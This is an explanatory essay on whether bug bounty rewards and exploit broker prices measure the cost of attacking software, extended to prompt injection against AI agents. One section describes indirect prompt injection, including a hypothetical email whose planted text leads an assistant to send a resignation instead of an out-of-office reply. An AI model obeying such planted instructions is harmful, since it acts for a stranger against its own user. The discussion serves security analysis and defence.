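# Bug Bounty Payouts and Exploit Prices as Measures of What It Costs to Attack an AI Agent

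## Bug bounties, exploit brokers and prompt injection

A bug bounty program is a company's offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. An exploit broker is a firm that buys working attacks and resells them, mostly to governments and their suppliers. Both publish prices. Attackers don't publish their expenses, so these prices are among the few public figures on what it costs to break into software. AI developers also offer bounties. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that a new Google program for AI products would pay up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data through one of the company's flagship products.

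Attacker cost is the time, skill and money an attacker must expect to spend, and the risk they must expect to take, to get one working attack. If bounties measured this cost, a customer could compare the security of two AI assistants by comparing their bounties. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a way to hijack its assistant. Whether this means that a hijack costs about $20,000 to produce depends on what the bounty buys.

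### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system should prevent. For example, the programmer who wrote the part of a phone's photo app that opens pictures may assume that a file's stated size is always true. Someone can then build a picture file that states a small size but contains far more data, and the excess overwrites memory that the app uses for other things.

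At first the oversized picture only crashes the app. An exploit is a working method that uses one or more vulnerabilities to get a result an attacker wants. In this example, it is a picture that makes the app run the attacker's instructions when the owner opens it. Turning a crash into an exploit can be difficult. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that many crashes give an attacker nothing useful, and that an exploit that runs reliably on a test machine may still fail against a well-defended target.

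Even a reliable exploit gives the attacker control of only the photo app. Phones isolate apps from one another, so reading the owner's messages takes a second flaw, in the operating system, and perhaps a third. Brokers pay most for several exploits joined together, called an exploit chain.

If the phone's maker does not yet know about the flaw, the flaw is called a zero-day, and so is an exploit for it. "Zero" is the number of days the maker has known. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, use a slightly wider definition that includes any vulnerability without a public fix. Under their definition, a flaw that has been reported to the maker is still a zero-day until the maker releases an update, and phones are just as exposed until then.

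### Two ways to sell the photo flaw

One way for a researcher to make money from the flaw is to sell it to the phone's maker. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, traces the term "bug bounty program" to the browser company Netscape, which set aside $50,000 for one in 1995, on condition that nobody disclosed the flaws it paid for. Google followed in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. Few smaller firms joined until platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to run programs for them.

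The company first publishes a scope, meaning the products it wants people to test, and usually a list of rewards. The researcher sends in a report with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Staff then triage incoming reports by checking, reproducing and ranking them, and much of the researchers' work goes unpaid at this stage. Wachs notes that companies rarely reward a flaw that someone else has already reported. Microsoft pays only for the first eligible report of an issue and keeps sole discretion over which reports qualify. A researcher can therefore spend a month on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first.

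Next the company rates how serious the flaw is, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database classes scores of 9.0 and above as critical (*Vulnerability Metrics*). The base score comes from an equation that combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how much harm follows. The designers of CVSS fitted this equation to expert opinion (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*).

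The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does not count the effort spent finding a flaw. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns the standard, analysts must assume that the attacker already has perfect knowledge of the flaw, and "need not consider the means by which the vulnerability was identified". The component for attack complexity also leaves out how much time or how many attempts an attacker would need. A flaw that took a year to find and one that took an afternoon get the same score if they are equally easy to use and equally harmful. Where a company sets rewards by severity, the amount does not reflect the finder's effort either.

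The company then pays. Google, for example, lists standard rewards by class of flaw, adjusts them for factors such as report quality, and credits reporters on a public leaderboard. The credit matters because a record of breaking into well-known companies helps people get security jobs. In a 2019 HackerOne survey that Wachs cites, around 40% of respondents said they took part to learn and build a career, against 14% who did it for the money. The sample was not representative, but people who work partly for reputation may accept sums that would not cover their hours, which is one reason to be careful about inferring costs from payouts.

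Finally the maker fixes the photo app and sends out an update. On every phone that installs it, the exploit is dead.

Researchers can also sell an exploit to a broker. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010), a blog post by an American firm, is old but unusually specific about the steps. The researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement, proves their identity and describes the exploit on a form. Netragard and the end buyer agree on a value from that description alone. The researcher then accepts or rejects the price, and hands over the code only after accepting. Netragard tests the code, the researcher signs away all rights to it, and the researcher is paid in three equal installments over three months. Netragard does not give a reason for the installments, but they presumably protect the buyer if the flaw becomes public in the meantime. Bidding started at around $15,000. Crowdfense,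 another broker, describes a similar sequence of submission, review, contract, testing and payment in its own publicity.

Netragard insisted on exclusivity, named neither its buyers nor its researchers, and resold what it bought to clients in the United States. It wrote that in most cases the exploits never became public. If the phone's maker isn't told about a flaw, it can't fix it, and the client can keep using the exploit in secret until someone else finds the flaw. The maker pays to have the flaw fixed, while the broker's client pays for it to stay open, so they probably value it differently.

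### Agents that take orders from strangers

AI agents have a different kind of flaw. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, run code or browse the web. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads for its user, such as a web page or a document. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person.

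In December 2025, CyberScoop described a hypothetical case in which an attacker emails someone text meant for that person's AI assistant. When the user later asks the assistant to draft an out-of-office reply, it reads the inbox, treats the planted text as an instruction and sends a resignation message instead. A prompt injection that succeeds in making an agent act for the attacker is called a hijack. The attacker in this case never touches the user's computer and needs little more than an email address.

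People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own content rules, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, has complained about the mix-up. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output and no third party is attacked, whereas in a hijack the user is the victim. Companies pay differently for the two. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety problems in March, it accepted third-party injections that hijack a victim's agent but excluded jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

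OpenAI also required the hijack to work at least 50% of the time. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an injection that succeeds once may fail the next time. A working attack therefore has no definite price until someone specifies how often it must work. An attacker who can send the same email to ten thousand people may accept a success rate far below 50%.

The photo app's programmer can fix the flaw with a line or two of code that checks the file size. Prompt injection often has no comparable fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers learned to stop this by passing the visitor's input through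 a separate channel, so the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no separate channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, mark outside text as untrusted, or scan for suspicious content. David C, a technical director at the Centre, expects these measures to make successful attacks less likely but not impossible, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. He has more confidence in ordinary code that limits what the agent may do, for instance by withholding powerful tools while it reads email from strangers. He thinks there is a good chance that a complete fix will never come, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

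When the phone's maker pays for the photo flaw, it can remove that flaw for good. An AI developer that pays for a hijack may learn of a missing restriction on a tool, which it can repair in the ordinary way, or it may get one example of a wording that works. In the second case, the next attacker might need only a different wording, so the first finder's effort is a poor guide to how much effort the next attack will take.

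### Five different sums

Much confusion about bounties comes from treating five quantities as one. One of these, the cost to find a flaw, is what the finder spends, including on failed attempts. Pesoli and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws that the AI company Anthropic ran with its model Mythos Preview. The run that found a much-discussed flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The whole campaign took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 for several dozen findings. Neither figure covers the labor of checking the results.

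The posted reward is the sum or maximum that a program advertises for a class of flaw. OpenAI's now reaches $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A payout is what a company pays for one report, and it is usually much smaller than the advertised maximum. Wachs gives a median of around $3,000 for a flaw rated critical on HackerOne in 2021. In October, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* that Google had paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain. XBOW's researchers had built it in six days with an OpenAI model. The full cost also includes the years those researchers spent learning their trade, but it still seems unlikely to have reached $250,000.

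A broker offer is the price a broker advertises, and for phone exploits these prices run into the millions. A sale price is the amount paid in a documented deal. Such deals rarely become public, and when one does, the two figures can differ widely. The US Department of Justice described one in 2026, after a court sentenced Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, to 87 months in prison. He had stolen eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a reseller to the Russian government, among others. The contracts promised an initial payment and further payments for support, up to $4 million in total. He received $1.3 million. He paid nothing to produce the components, but attacker cost also includes the risk of prison.

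Pesoli and colleagues distinguish an exploit's production cost from its market price. They argue that cost limits supply, but that price also depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, what legal risk it carries, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to achieve the same end. Opinions differ on how much weight to give each factor.

One answer to the opening question is that prices measure attacker cost at least roughly, because skilled people will not keep selling exploits for less than the work costs them, and prices rise as products become harder to break. The rival answer is that a payout reflects the buyer's budget and the kinds of report it wants to attract, so a hijack that earns $20,000 may have cost its finder a small fraction of that or several times as much.

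## The view that exploit prices measure the cost of attack

The idea that a price can measure security is older than most bounty programs. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) argued that customers would pay for safer software if they could recognize it, but they couldn't, so developers had little reason to build it. Advertising security features didn't help, because competitors soon copied the features. Oracle had promoted its software as "unbreakable", and researchers then reported new flaws in it. Schechter wanted to give customers a measure of security in dollars.

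Schechter called this figure the cost to break, and defined it as the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in the system. The idea came from cryptography, where researchers estimate what an attacker would have to spend to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Schechter reasoned that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money.

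This no longer holds if the thief can use the same attack ten times, as Schechter conceded in a footnote. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) considers a thief who uses one flaw against many organizations that have installed the same software. The cost of the attack must then be compared with everything the thief can take from all of them. Cost is also only one part of the risk. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a poster that Schechter co-wrote, lists three others: how many potential attackers there are, what they stand to gain, and what they risk by attacking.

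Cryptographers can estimate the cost of breaking a cipher by counting the computing steps, but nobody can calculate how long it will take to find an unknown mistake in a phone's software. Schechter therefore suggested paying people to look. The encryption company RSA had already made a similar offer of up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys its system used. While the money went unclaimed, customers had some assurance that breaking a key cost at least that much.

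The computer scientist Jean Camp and the economist Catherine Wolfram argued in 2000 that an insecure computer is like a polluting factory, because its owner does not bear all the harm it causes. In *Pricing Security*, they made a rival proposal for pricing flaws, a market in vulnerability credits modeled on pollution pricing. Schechter objected that nobody could set the value of a credit fairly. Camp and Wolfram suggested using the processing power of the machine an attacker takes over, but the information on the machine might matter far more. Schechter also thought the market did not need a government to start it, since any company could offer money for flaws in its own product or a competitor's.

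### When a search is worth starting

To see how a reward could reveal a cost, consider a researcher who is deciding whether to look for flaws in a phone. The researcher must first spend time and money learning how the phone's software works, running tests and writing up the results, and recovers none of it if the search fails. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), which reworks Schechter's proposal, treats these as the entry costs of an auction, except that a tester can bear them and still have nothing to sell. The expected cost of the search is *c*.

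The researcher collects the reward, *R*, only after finding a flaw of the kind the company wants, reporting it before anyone else does, and getting the company to accept the report. If the chance that all of this happens is *p*, the researcher earns *p* times *R* on average.

The researcher may also value public credit, and Ozment recommends that companies name the finder, under a pseudonym if necessary, whenever they release a fix. Call the expected value of credit and any other benefits *b*, in dollars. A researcher who cares only about the average result, and neither enjoys nor fears the gamble, will start the search if

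*pR* + *b* ≥ *c*

Rearranging gives the smallest reward that would persuade this researcher to start:

*R* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / *p*

If the other benefits are worth nothing, this threshold is *c* divided by *p*, the researcher's average spending per accepted report, including failed searches. A researcher who succeeds in one search out of ten needs a reward ten times the cost of a search. An attacker also has to pay for failed searches, so the threshold is a plausible stand-in for the cost to break.

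The lowest bounty that makes a researcher's search worthwhile is an imperfect measure of what an attack costs. It overstates the cost because a criminal is more likely to succeed than a researcher. The criminal doesn't need a company's staff to accept a report, and can use a flaw that someone else has also found, as long as it remains open. Reputation has the opposite effect, because researchers who gain it from their findings will accept a lower bounty.

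Ozment adds that a tester has to learn a product only once, and can spread that effort over every flaw found afterward. A company that wants testers to start should therefore offer high rewards at first and commit to keeping the program open for a minimum period or until it has paid out a minimum sum. Exploit brokers seem to reason similarly. In September 2015, the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to hack an iPhone, and its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told Fortune (2015) that the sum was high enough "to motivate many talented researchers".

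### A reward that rises until someone claims it

A fixed reward gives only a rough idea of the cost. If a company offers $5,000 and gets twenty reports, most of the finders probably spent less than $5,000, and the company may have overpaid many of them. If it gets no reports, the cost may be just above $5,000 or a hundred times higher. Schechter's solution was to start with a small reward and raise it over time.

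Suppose Ana can find a flaw for about $300, and Ben, the next cheapest searcher, would need about $500. As the reward rises past $300, searching becomes worthwhile for Ana. She would like to wait for a bigger reward, but once it passes $500, Ben can find the same flaw and claim the money first. She therefore has a reason to report the flaw while the reward is between $300 and $500, and the company learns roughly what the cheapest search costs. Competition of this kind lets the market set the price to find, demonstrate and report a defect, which *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposed as the measure of a product's quality.

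The company then fixes the flaw, resets the reward to its starting level and lets it rise again. If testers find the easy flaws first, later claims should be for higher rewards. The successive claims would show how the cost of finding a flaw rises as the product improves.

Ozment describes this as a Dutch auction in reverse, because a single buyer raises the price until a seller accepts it, instead of a seller lowering it until a buyer does. In his example, an invented company starts the reward for flaws in unreleased software at $100 and adds a dollar an hour. (The paper gives the rate as a dollar a day, but its arithmetic uses hours.) After two weeks without a report, the reward is $436, and the company puts the software on sale. It now promises at least $250 for any security flaw. Customers use the software in new ways, and four reports come in. Then 32 days pass without a report, the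 reward reaches $1,018, and the company tells the trade press.

A company can use the same method to show that a competitor's product is weaker. In Ozment's example, the company pays an intermediary to offer $100 for a flaw in the competitor's software, and someone soon sells one. Schechter reasons that a criminal could have bought the flaw at that price too, so the competitor's product costs at most $100 to break. The company can claim that its own product costs at least $250 to break, provided it has fixed every reported flaw. The intermediary must keep the purchased flaw secret, or the competitor would get it for free and fix it.

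An unclaimed reward of $250 would thus prove that nobody able to take part expected to find a flaw for less than about $250. Ozment further concludes that the software can safely protect information worth up to $250 in total, across all customers, because a rational criminal who found a flaw would rather report it for $250 than risk prison for a theft that could bring in no more. That is a tiny sum for a popular product, but Ozment answers that criminals find it hard to turn stolen access into money, and that the figure is mainly useful for comparing products.

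For the proof to work, several assumptions have to hold:

- Skilled searchers know about the offer, have had time to search and believe that the company will pay. An unclaimed reward proves nothing on the day a company announces it. Ozment wants an independent party to judge reports and hold the money, because a company can save money by claiming that it already knew about a flaw.
- Those searchers may take part. In his doctoral thesis, which Ozment read in draft, Schechter asks for testers to have "full and complete" access to the product. Anonymous reports must count as well, so that people who bought a flaw illegally can also claim the reward.
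- They cannot sell the flaw elsewhere for more. Schechter expected the company to learn of most flaws on the black market, since anyone who had bought one cheaply could hand it in at a profit. Ozment points out that this leaves out flaws worth more to criminals than the reward, and flaws that the finder would rather use personally.
- The company fixes what it buys. Otherwise an attacker can use a known flaw, and the cost of finding a new one doesn't matter.

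Even if all of these hold, a single bounty claim can be misleading, because an ordinary user may find a flaw by accident. Several claims at similar rewards are better evidence than one.

Ozment is also less confident than Schechter that paying for flaws keeps them from criminals. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the same flaw to criminals as one that will work until the company fixes it. He suggests withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the fix, though this deters only testers who could resell the flaw for less than the amount withheld. Rewards are also expensive for the company. If it advertises a $20,000 level of security, it has to pay $20,000 for each new flaw reported, and reports tend to arrive in a rush just after release. A company could therefore advertise a lower figure because it can't afford more, even if its product is hard to break.

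### What brokers have offered for phones

Exploit brokers' prices come close to a natural test of this theory. A researcher with a working phone exploit can often get more from a broker than from the phone's maker, so a broker's offer is less likely to violate the assumption about outside sales. Brokers also ask for the complete, reliable exploit chains that attackers need. They have advertised prices for more than ten years, adjusting them as exploits became scarce or plentiful. If hardening a phone raises the cost of a search or lowers its chance of success, the entry condition implies that brokers must offer more to keep their suppliers working.

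Zerodium's early prices fit this account. In September 2016, it tripled its regular offer for full control of an up-to-date iPhone from $500,000 to $1.5 million and doubled its Android offer to $200,000, according to Fortune (2016). Bekrar said, in remarks reproduced by Apple World Today, that prices were "directly linked to the difficulty" of building a full chain, and that the new versions of both systems were much harder to exploit. Fortune also reported his claim that sophisticated exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve on the iPhone than on Android. But $1.5 million is exactly 7.5 times $200,000, so the figure looks like the ratio of his own prices rather than a separate estimate of difficulty.

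By early 2019, Zerodium was offering $2 million for a zero-click iPhone exploit, an attack that needs no action by the phone's owner. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* quotes an explanation that cites both harder targets and growing demand. These two causes are hard to separate while every price is rising, because governments that want more exploits will bid up the price even if the exploits are no harder to build.

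The price changes of September 2019 are more informative because they went in both directions. Zerodium raised its top offer for a zero-click Android chain to $2.5 million, and Android exploits were worth more than iPhone ones for the first time (Paganini, 2019). It also cut its offer for a one-click iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar told reporters that iPhone exploits had "flooded" the market and that Zerodium had begun to refuse some of them (9to5Mac, 2019). He said Android chains had become very hard and time-consuming to develop. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the computer security team that serves the EU's institutions, also named improved Android security as a possible cause of the higher Android price.

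The cost view predicts this pattern. When many people could produce an iPhone chain for less than $1.5 million, Zerodium no longer had to offer so much. But Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, told Vice that although more iPhone chains were on sale, many were not good enough for intelligence agencies. If he was right, the cost of a good chain may have fallen less than the price did.

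Prices for the best chains kept rising. Crowdfense's 2019 list offered up to $3 million for iPhone or Android exploits, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. Its 2024 list offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $5 million for Android, as Pesoli and colleagues record. It also offered up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome. The top iPhone price was seven times the $1 million that Zerodium had offered nine years earlier.

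People in the trade mostly attribute the increase to hardening. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report in which industry participants said that exploits had become more complex and took longer to build. CPO Magazine adds that each flaw in an exploit chain might once have sold for a high price on its own. The developer has to find all of them, and if the phone's maker fixes any one before the sale, the chain may stop working. People in the trade have something to gain from this account, since a broker that calls phones hard to break is also advertising its exploits. Even so, the account matches the 2019 price cut, which a broker interested only in promoting its exploits would have had little reason to announce.

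The largest offers fit the theory worst. In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its maximum price for iPhone or Android exploits to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market" (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). Its offers for lesser exploits started at $200,000. About six months later, the top iPhone price on Crowdfense's new list was roughly a third of Operation Zero's maximum. The phones were much the same, so the two top prices can't both be the cost of breaking into one.

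Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed and had not updated them, SecurityWeek reported. Other possible explanations, according to CPO Magazine, are that Operation Zero never meant to pay the full $20 million or that the Russian government was willing to pay more than the going rate. Few researchers in NATO countries could safely sell to a Russian broker, so the $20 million may also include payment for legal risk or reflect a smaller pool of suppliers.

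In 2025, a startup called Advanced Security Solutions also offered $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. TechCrunch's *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* attributes the rise in prices to both demand and better defenses. Crowdfense doesn't seem to have published a new list in 2026, and ForkLog gives Crowdfense's current maximums as the same $7 million and $5 million. ForkLog also argues that Apple and Google now release updates faster, so exploits stop working sooner. If so, the cost of keeping access to a phone has risen along with the cost of gaining it, because attackers have to replace exploits more often.

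All of these are offers, not documented sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, labels brokers' public lists "offer only" and ranks them as weaker evidence of prices than leaked invoices, government disclosures and press reports. Schechter's upper bound needs an actual purchase, because only a purchase shows that someone was willing to supply the exploit at that price. His lower bound needs an offer that people have tried and failed to meet, but brokers do not usually announce how many submissions they receive. The broker lists are therefore good evidence that attacks on phones have become more expensive over the years, but weaker evidence of what any one attack costs.

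### A dollar figure for AI agents

Developers and researchers usually measure an AI agent's resistance to prompt injection by sending it a set of test injections and reporting the share that succeed. This success rate depends heavily on the set, so developers who use different sets can't compare their results. If the set contains only old or clumsy attacks, the rate may be close to zero even though a patient attacker could hijack the agent in an afternoon. The rate also doesn't show what happens after a failure, when a real attacker would reword the injection and try again.

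Cost to break would avoid some of these problems. People seeking a reward choose their own methods and change them when they fail, so the reward that finally draws a successful hijack reflects the best attacks anyone thought worth developing. A bank deciding whether to let an agent read its customers' email could compare that reward with what a hijacker might steal. The bank would have to count the losses of every customer whose agent the same message could fool, as with the thief in Schechter and Smith's paper.

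Dollars would also put agents on the same scale as other software. Participants in the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Ireland in October 2026 earned more than $1.2 million, including $560,000 for exploits against Google's Pixel 10 phone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The contest also paid for attacks on AI infrastructure and coding tools, so payouts could be used to compare a phone with a coding assistant, which success rates would not allow.

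The assumption about repairs is the hardest to meet for agents. Schechter's lower bound applies only after the company has fixed every reported flaw, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection completely, so people might never stop claiming a standing reward. A rising reward could still be useful, because the level at which people kept claiming it would approximate the cost of the next working injection. If a developer retrained its agent and claims then came in only at twice the previous reward, customers would have good reason to think the new version was harder to hijack, provided that as many skilled people were still searching.

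## The view that bounty payouts reflect the buyer's policy

Schechter's measure requires a company to keep raising its reward until someone claims it, and few companies do this. Most publish a table of rewards, decide which reports qualify, and change the figures when they see fit. On the rival view, a payout mainly reflects what the company chose to pay. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish the cost of producing an exploit from its price, and treat bounties as a sign of what large software companies are willing to reward.

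### A market with one buyer

Suppose a researcher spends $8,000 worth of time finding a flaw in a company's online email service. Criminals might pay for it, but selling outside the official programs is often a legal gray area, according to CyberScoop, and brings no public credit. For most flaws in a company's own service, the company is the only buyer a researcher can approach without legal risk.

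The $8,000 spent finding the flaw is gone whether or not the researcher reports it, so the researcher gains from any reward that exceeds the cost of the remaining work, say $500 worth of time to write the report and answer questions. An offer of $3,000 is therefore worth accepting. The company might have paid $100,000 to avoid the break-in that the flaw made possible. Any sum between $500 and $100,000 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and with no rival bidding, the company picks the sum. It can pay less than the flaw cost to find and far less than the flaw is worth.

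Wachs notes that a company is most tempted to underpay when it expects to deal with a researcher only once. The main restraint is the risk that other researchers will hear about it and stay away, which the company weighs against its budget.

A company can also spoil an attacker's exploit without paying what the exploit is worth, because different people often find the same flaw. Scary Beast Security's *bug bounties vs black grey markets* (2011) gives an example from that year's Pwn2Own contest. The French exploit firm VUPEN broke into Apple's Safari browser through a flaw in WebKit, code that Safari then shared with Chrome. The researcher Martin Barbella had independently reported the same flaw to Chrome's developers, who fixed it before the contest and paid him $1,000, an amount that does not indicate what VUPEN spent.

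### Terms the company sets

Companies also choose to pay for more than the flaw itself. In 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive products to $151,515. TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards* quoted its engineers as saying that this was $101,010 for the flaw, multiplied by 1.5 for an exceptional report, so $50,505 of the reward pays for the write-up. In Google's program for mobile apps, the top reward of $450,000 likewise requires a proposed fix and an analysis of the flaw's root cause, SecurityWeek reported. Two researchers could therefore find the same flaw with the same effort and earn very different sums.

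A low reward may only mean that the company spends its security budget elsewhere. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of research with economists at MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control the market for flaws. It recommends paying for better bug-finding tools as a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of zero-days. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programs, so it had no obvious reason to understate the importance of bounty prices.

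Part of the payment isn't money. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) reports that some programs offer no cash, and *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) records that Nokia is one of many companies that thank researchers in a public hall of fame. Flaws reported to programs that offer no cash have a price of zero, even though they took time to find. Even Google paid researchers less than $20,000 each on average in 2024, when it gave just under $12 million to more than 600 of them (Google, 2025).

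Many programs also offer legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Wachs writes that this has real value because companies in the 1990s sometimes responded to reports by turning the researcher in to the authorities. The work a given sum can attract also depends on where the researcher lives. CyberScoop points out that a bounty of $5,000 or $10,000 may equal a developer's yearly salary in a lower-wage country.

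### How a company would choose its best reward

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, work out which reward would maximize a company's profit. In their model, the company picks a release date and a reward, and then researchers and criminals race to find a severe flaw. If a researcher wins, the company pays the reward. If a criminal wins, the company suffers a break-in. With simpler letters than the paper's, the best reward for a severe flaw is

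*R* = ½ (*L* + *G* × *e*/*f* − *V*) − ½ × *e*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1) / (*mK*)

The letters have these meanings:

- *L* is the company's total loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, including repairs, fines and lost customers.
- *G* is what a criminal who finds it first can expect to gain.
- *V* is what public credit is worth to the researcher who finds it.
- *e* and *f* set how much a given intensity of searching costs researchers and criminals.
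- *n* and *m* are the numbers of expert researchers and criminals.
- *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the product goes on sale. It is a probability, not a count of flaws.

Suppose there are three researchers and two criminals, *L* is $52,000, *G* is $10,000, *V* is $2,000, and *K* is 50%. Suppose also that *e* and *f* are both $2,000, so searching at full effort costs anyone $1,000. The first half of the formula comes to $30,000 and the second to $20,000, so the best reward is $10,000.

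If a severe flaw exists, a $10,000 reward gives researchers a 63% chance of finding it before criminals do, against 48% with no cash reward. Another $1,000 would add 1.5 percentage points. Each time a researcher finds the flaw first, the company avoids a $52,000 loss and pays the $10,000 reward, saving $42,000, so the extra 1.5 points are worth $630. But the company would also pay the extra $1,000 in the 63% of cases where researchers already find the flaw first, which costs $630 on average. Raising the reward beyond $10,000 therefore costs more than it saves.

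In this example, the three researchers together spend about $1,080 on searching, and the company pays out 31.5% of the time. They therefore spend about $3,400 on searching per paid report, roughly a third of the reward.

| Change from the starting case | Best reward |
|---|---|
| No change | $10,000 |
| Company's loss rises from $52,000 to $60,000 | $14,000 |
| Criminal's gain rises from $10,000 to $16,000 | $13,000 |
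| Credit is worth $4,000 to the finder instead of $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Searching costs everyone 10% more | $8,000 |
| Chance that a severe flaw remains falls from 50% to 40% | $5,000 |

The last two rows contradict the cost view. When searching takes more work or flaws are rarer, researchers respond less to a bigger reward, so the company gets less protection for each extra dollar and offers a smaller reward. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that the best reward declines as testing before release removes flaws. The best reward can therefore be lower for a product that is harder to attack. Suppose one developer pays $10,000 for a hijack of its AI assistant and another pays $5,000. Schechter's reasoning would suggest that the first assistant is harder to hijack, but in this model the second assistant may have fewer flaws left to find.

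Under the model's assumption that non-severe flaws are worth nothing to criminals, the best reward for reporting one is half the expected cost of leaving it for users to find. If users have a 30% chance of running into a flaw, and the company would then spend $2,000 dealing with it, the expected cost is $600 and the best reward is $300. The number of reports rises in proportion to the reward, but the company saves less on each one. At $200 it saves $400 per report, and at $400 it saves $200 on each of twice as many reports, so the total saving is the same. The total is largest halfway between, at $300.

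The staff time spent on triage can also lower a company's best reward. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, extend the model to include this cost. In their main example, a company that ignores it sets its reward at 20.46, in the model's own units, and attracts about 26 expert researchers. When the company includes a triage cost, its best reward falls to 17.34 and about 15 take part, although the software is equally hard to break in both cases.

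In the model, someone always finds the product's remaining flaw, and only who finds it varies. This leaves out the case that matters most to the cost view, in which the product is so hard to break that nobody finds the flaw. The model also assumes that researchers and criminals are after the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues doubt this, partly because the RAND study of zero-days found that less than 1% of privately held flaws came to light elsewhere within 90 days. Over fourteen years, the figure was about 40%. If the two groups rarely search in the same places, a bigger reward protects a company less than the model implies.

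### Eleven years of the same table

Google's main bounty program offers a historical test of this view. Its rewards did not change substantially from 2013 until July 2024, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at Google. In June 2013, SecurityWeek reported that Google had raised its reward for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site, from $500 to $3,133.70 for its less sensitive products. When Ukrainska Pravda (2024) compared Google's old and new rewards eleven years later, the old figure for such a flaw was still $3,133.70. US consumer prices had risen by about a third by then, so the reward had lost about a quarter of its value.

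Google's engineers wrote in 2024 that its systems had become more secure and that finding flaws was taking much longer. Its rewards did not closely track that growing difficulty. Google raised many of them on a single day, July 11, rather than gradually as flaws became harder to find. The standard reward for cross-site scripting on one of its sites went from $3,133.70 to $10,000, and the reward for a logic flaw that lets someone take over a Gmail account went from $13,337 to $50,000.

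The table mostly stayed the same, but in March 2017 Google raised its top reward from $20,000 to $31,337, and another from $10,000 to $13,337. In *VRP news from Nullcon*, Armour (2017) explained for Google that severe flaws had become harder to identify and that researchers needed more time to find them. Google had given much the same reason in 2013.

This record doesn't fully fit either view. The long gaps suggest that Google changed its rewards when it decided to, but each time it cited difficulty as a reason to pay more. In the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, however, extra difficulty alone usually lowers the best reward. The model can still fit if the possible harm grew faster than the difficulty, which is plausible because people keep more and more of their lives in Google accounts. Google doesn't mention this in its explanations.

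### Why a company cannot ignore costs for long

Defenders of the cost view can reply that the single-buyer argument works only once per researcher. A company can underpay for a flaw someone has already found, but the researcher who spent $8,000 and accepted $3,000 now knows what it pays, and has no reason to search there again unless credit or luck makes up the difference. If the company keeps rewards too low for too long, it stops getting good reports.

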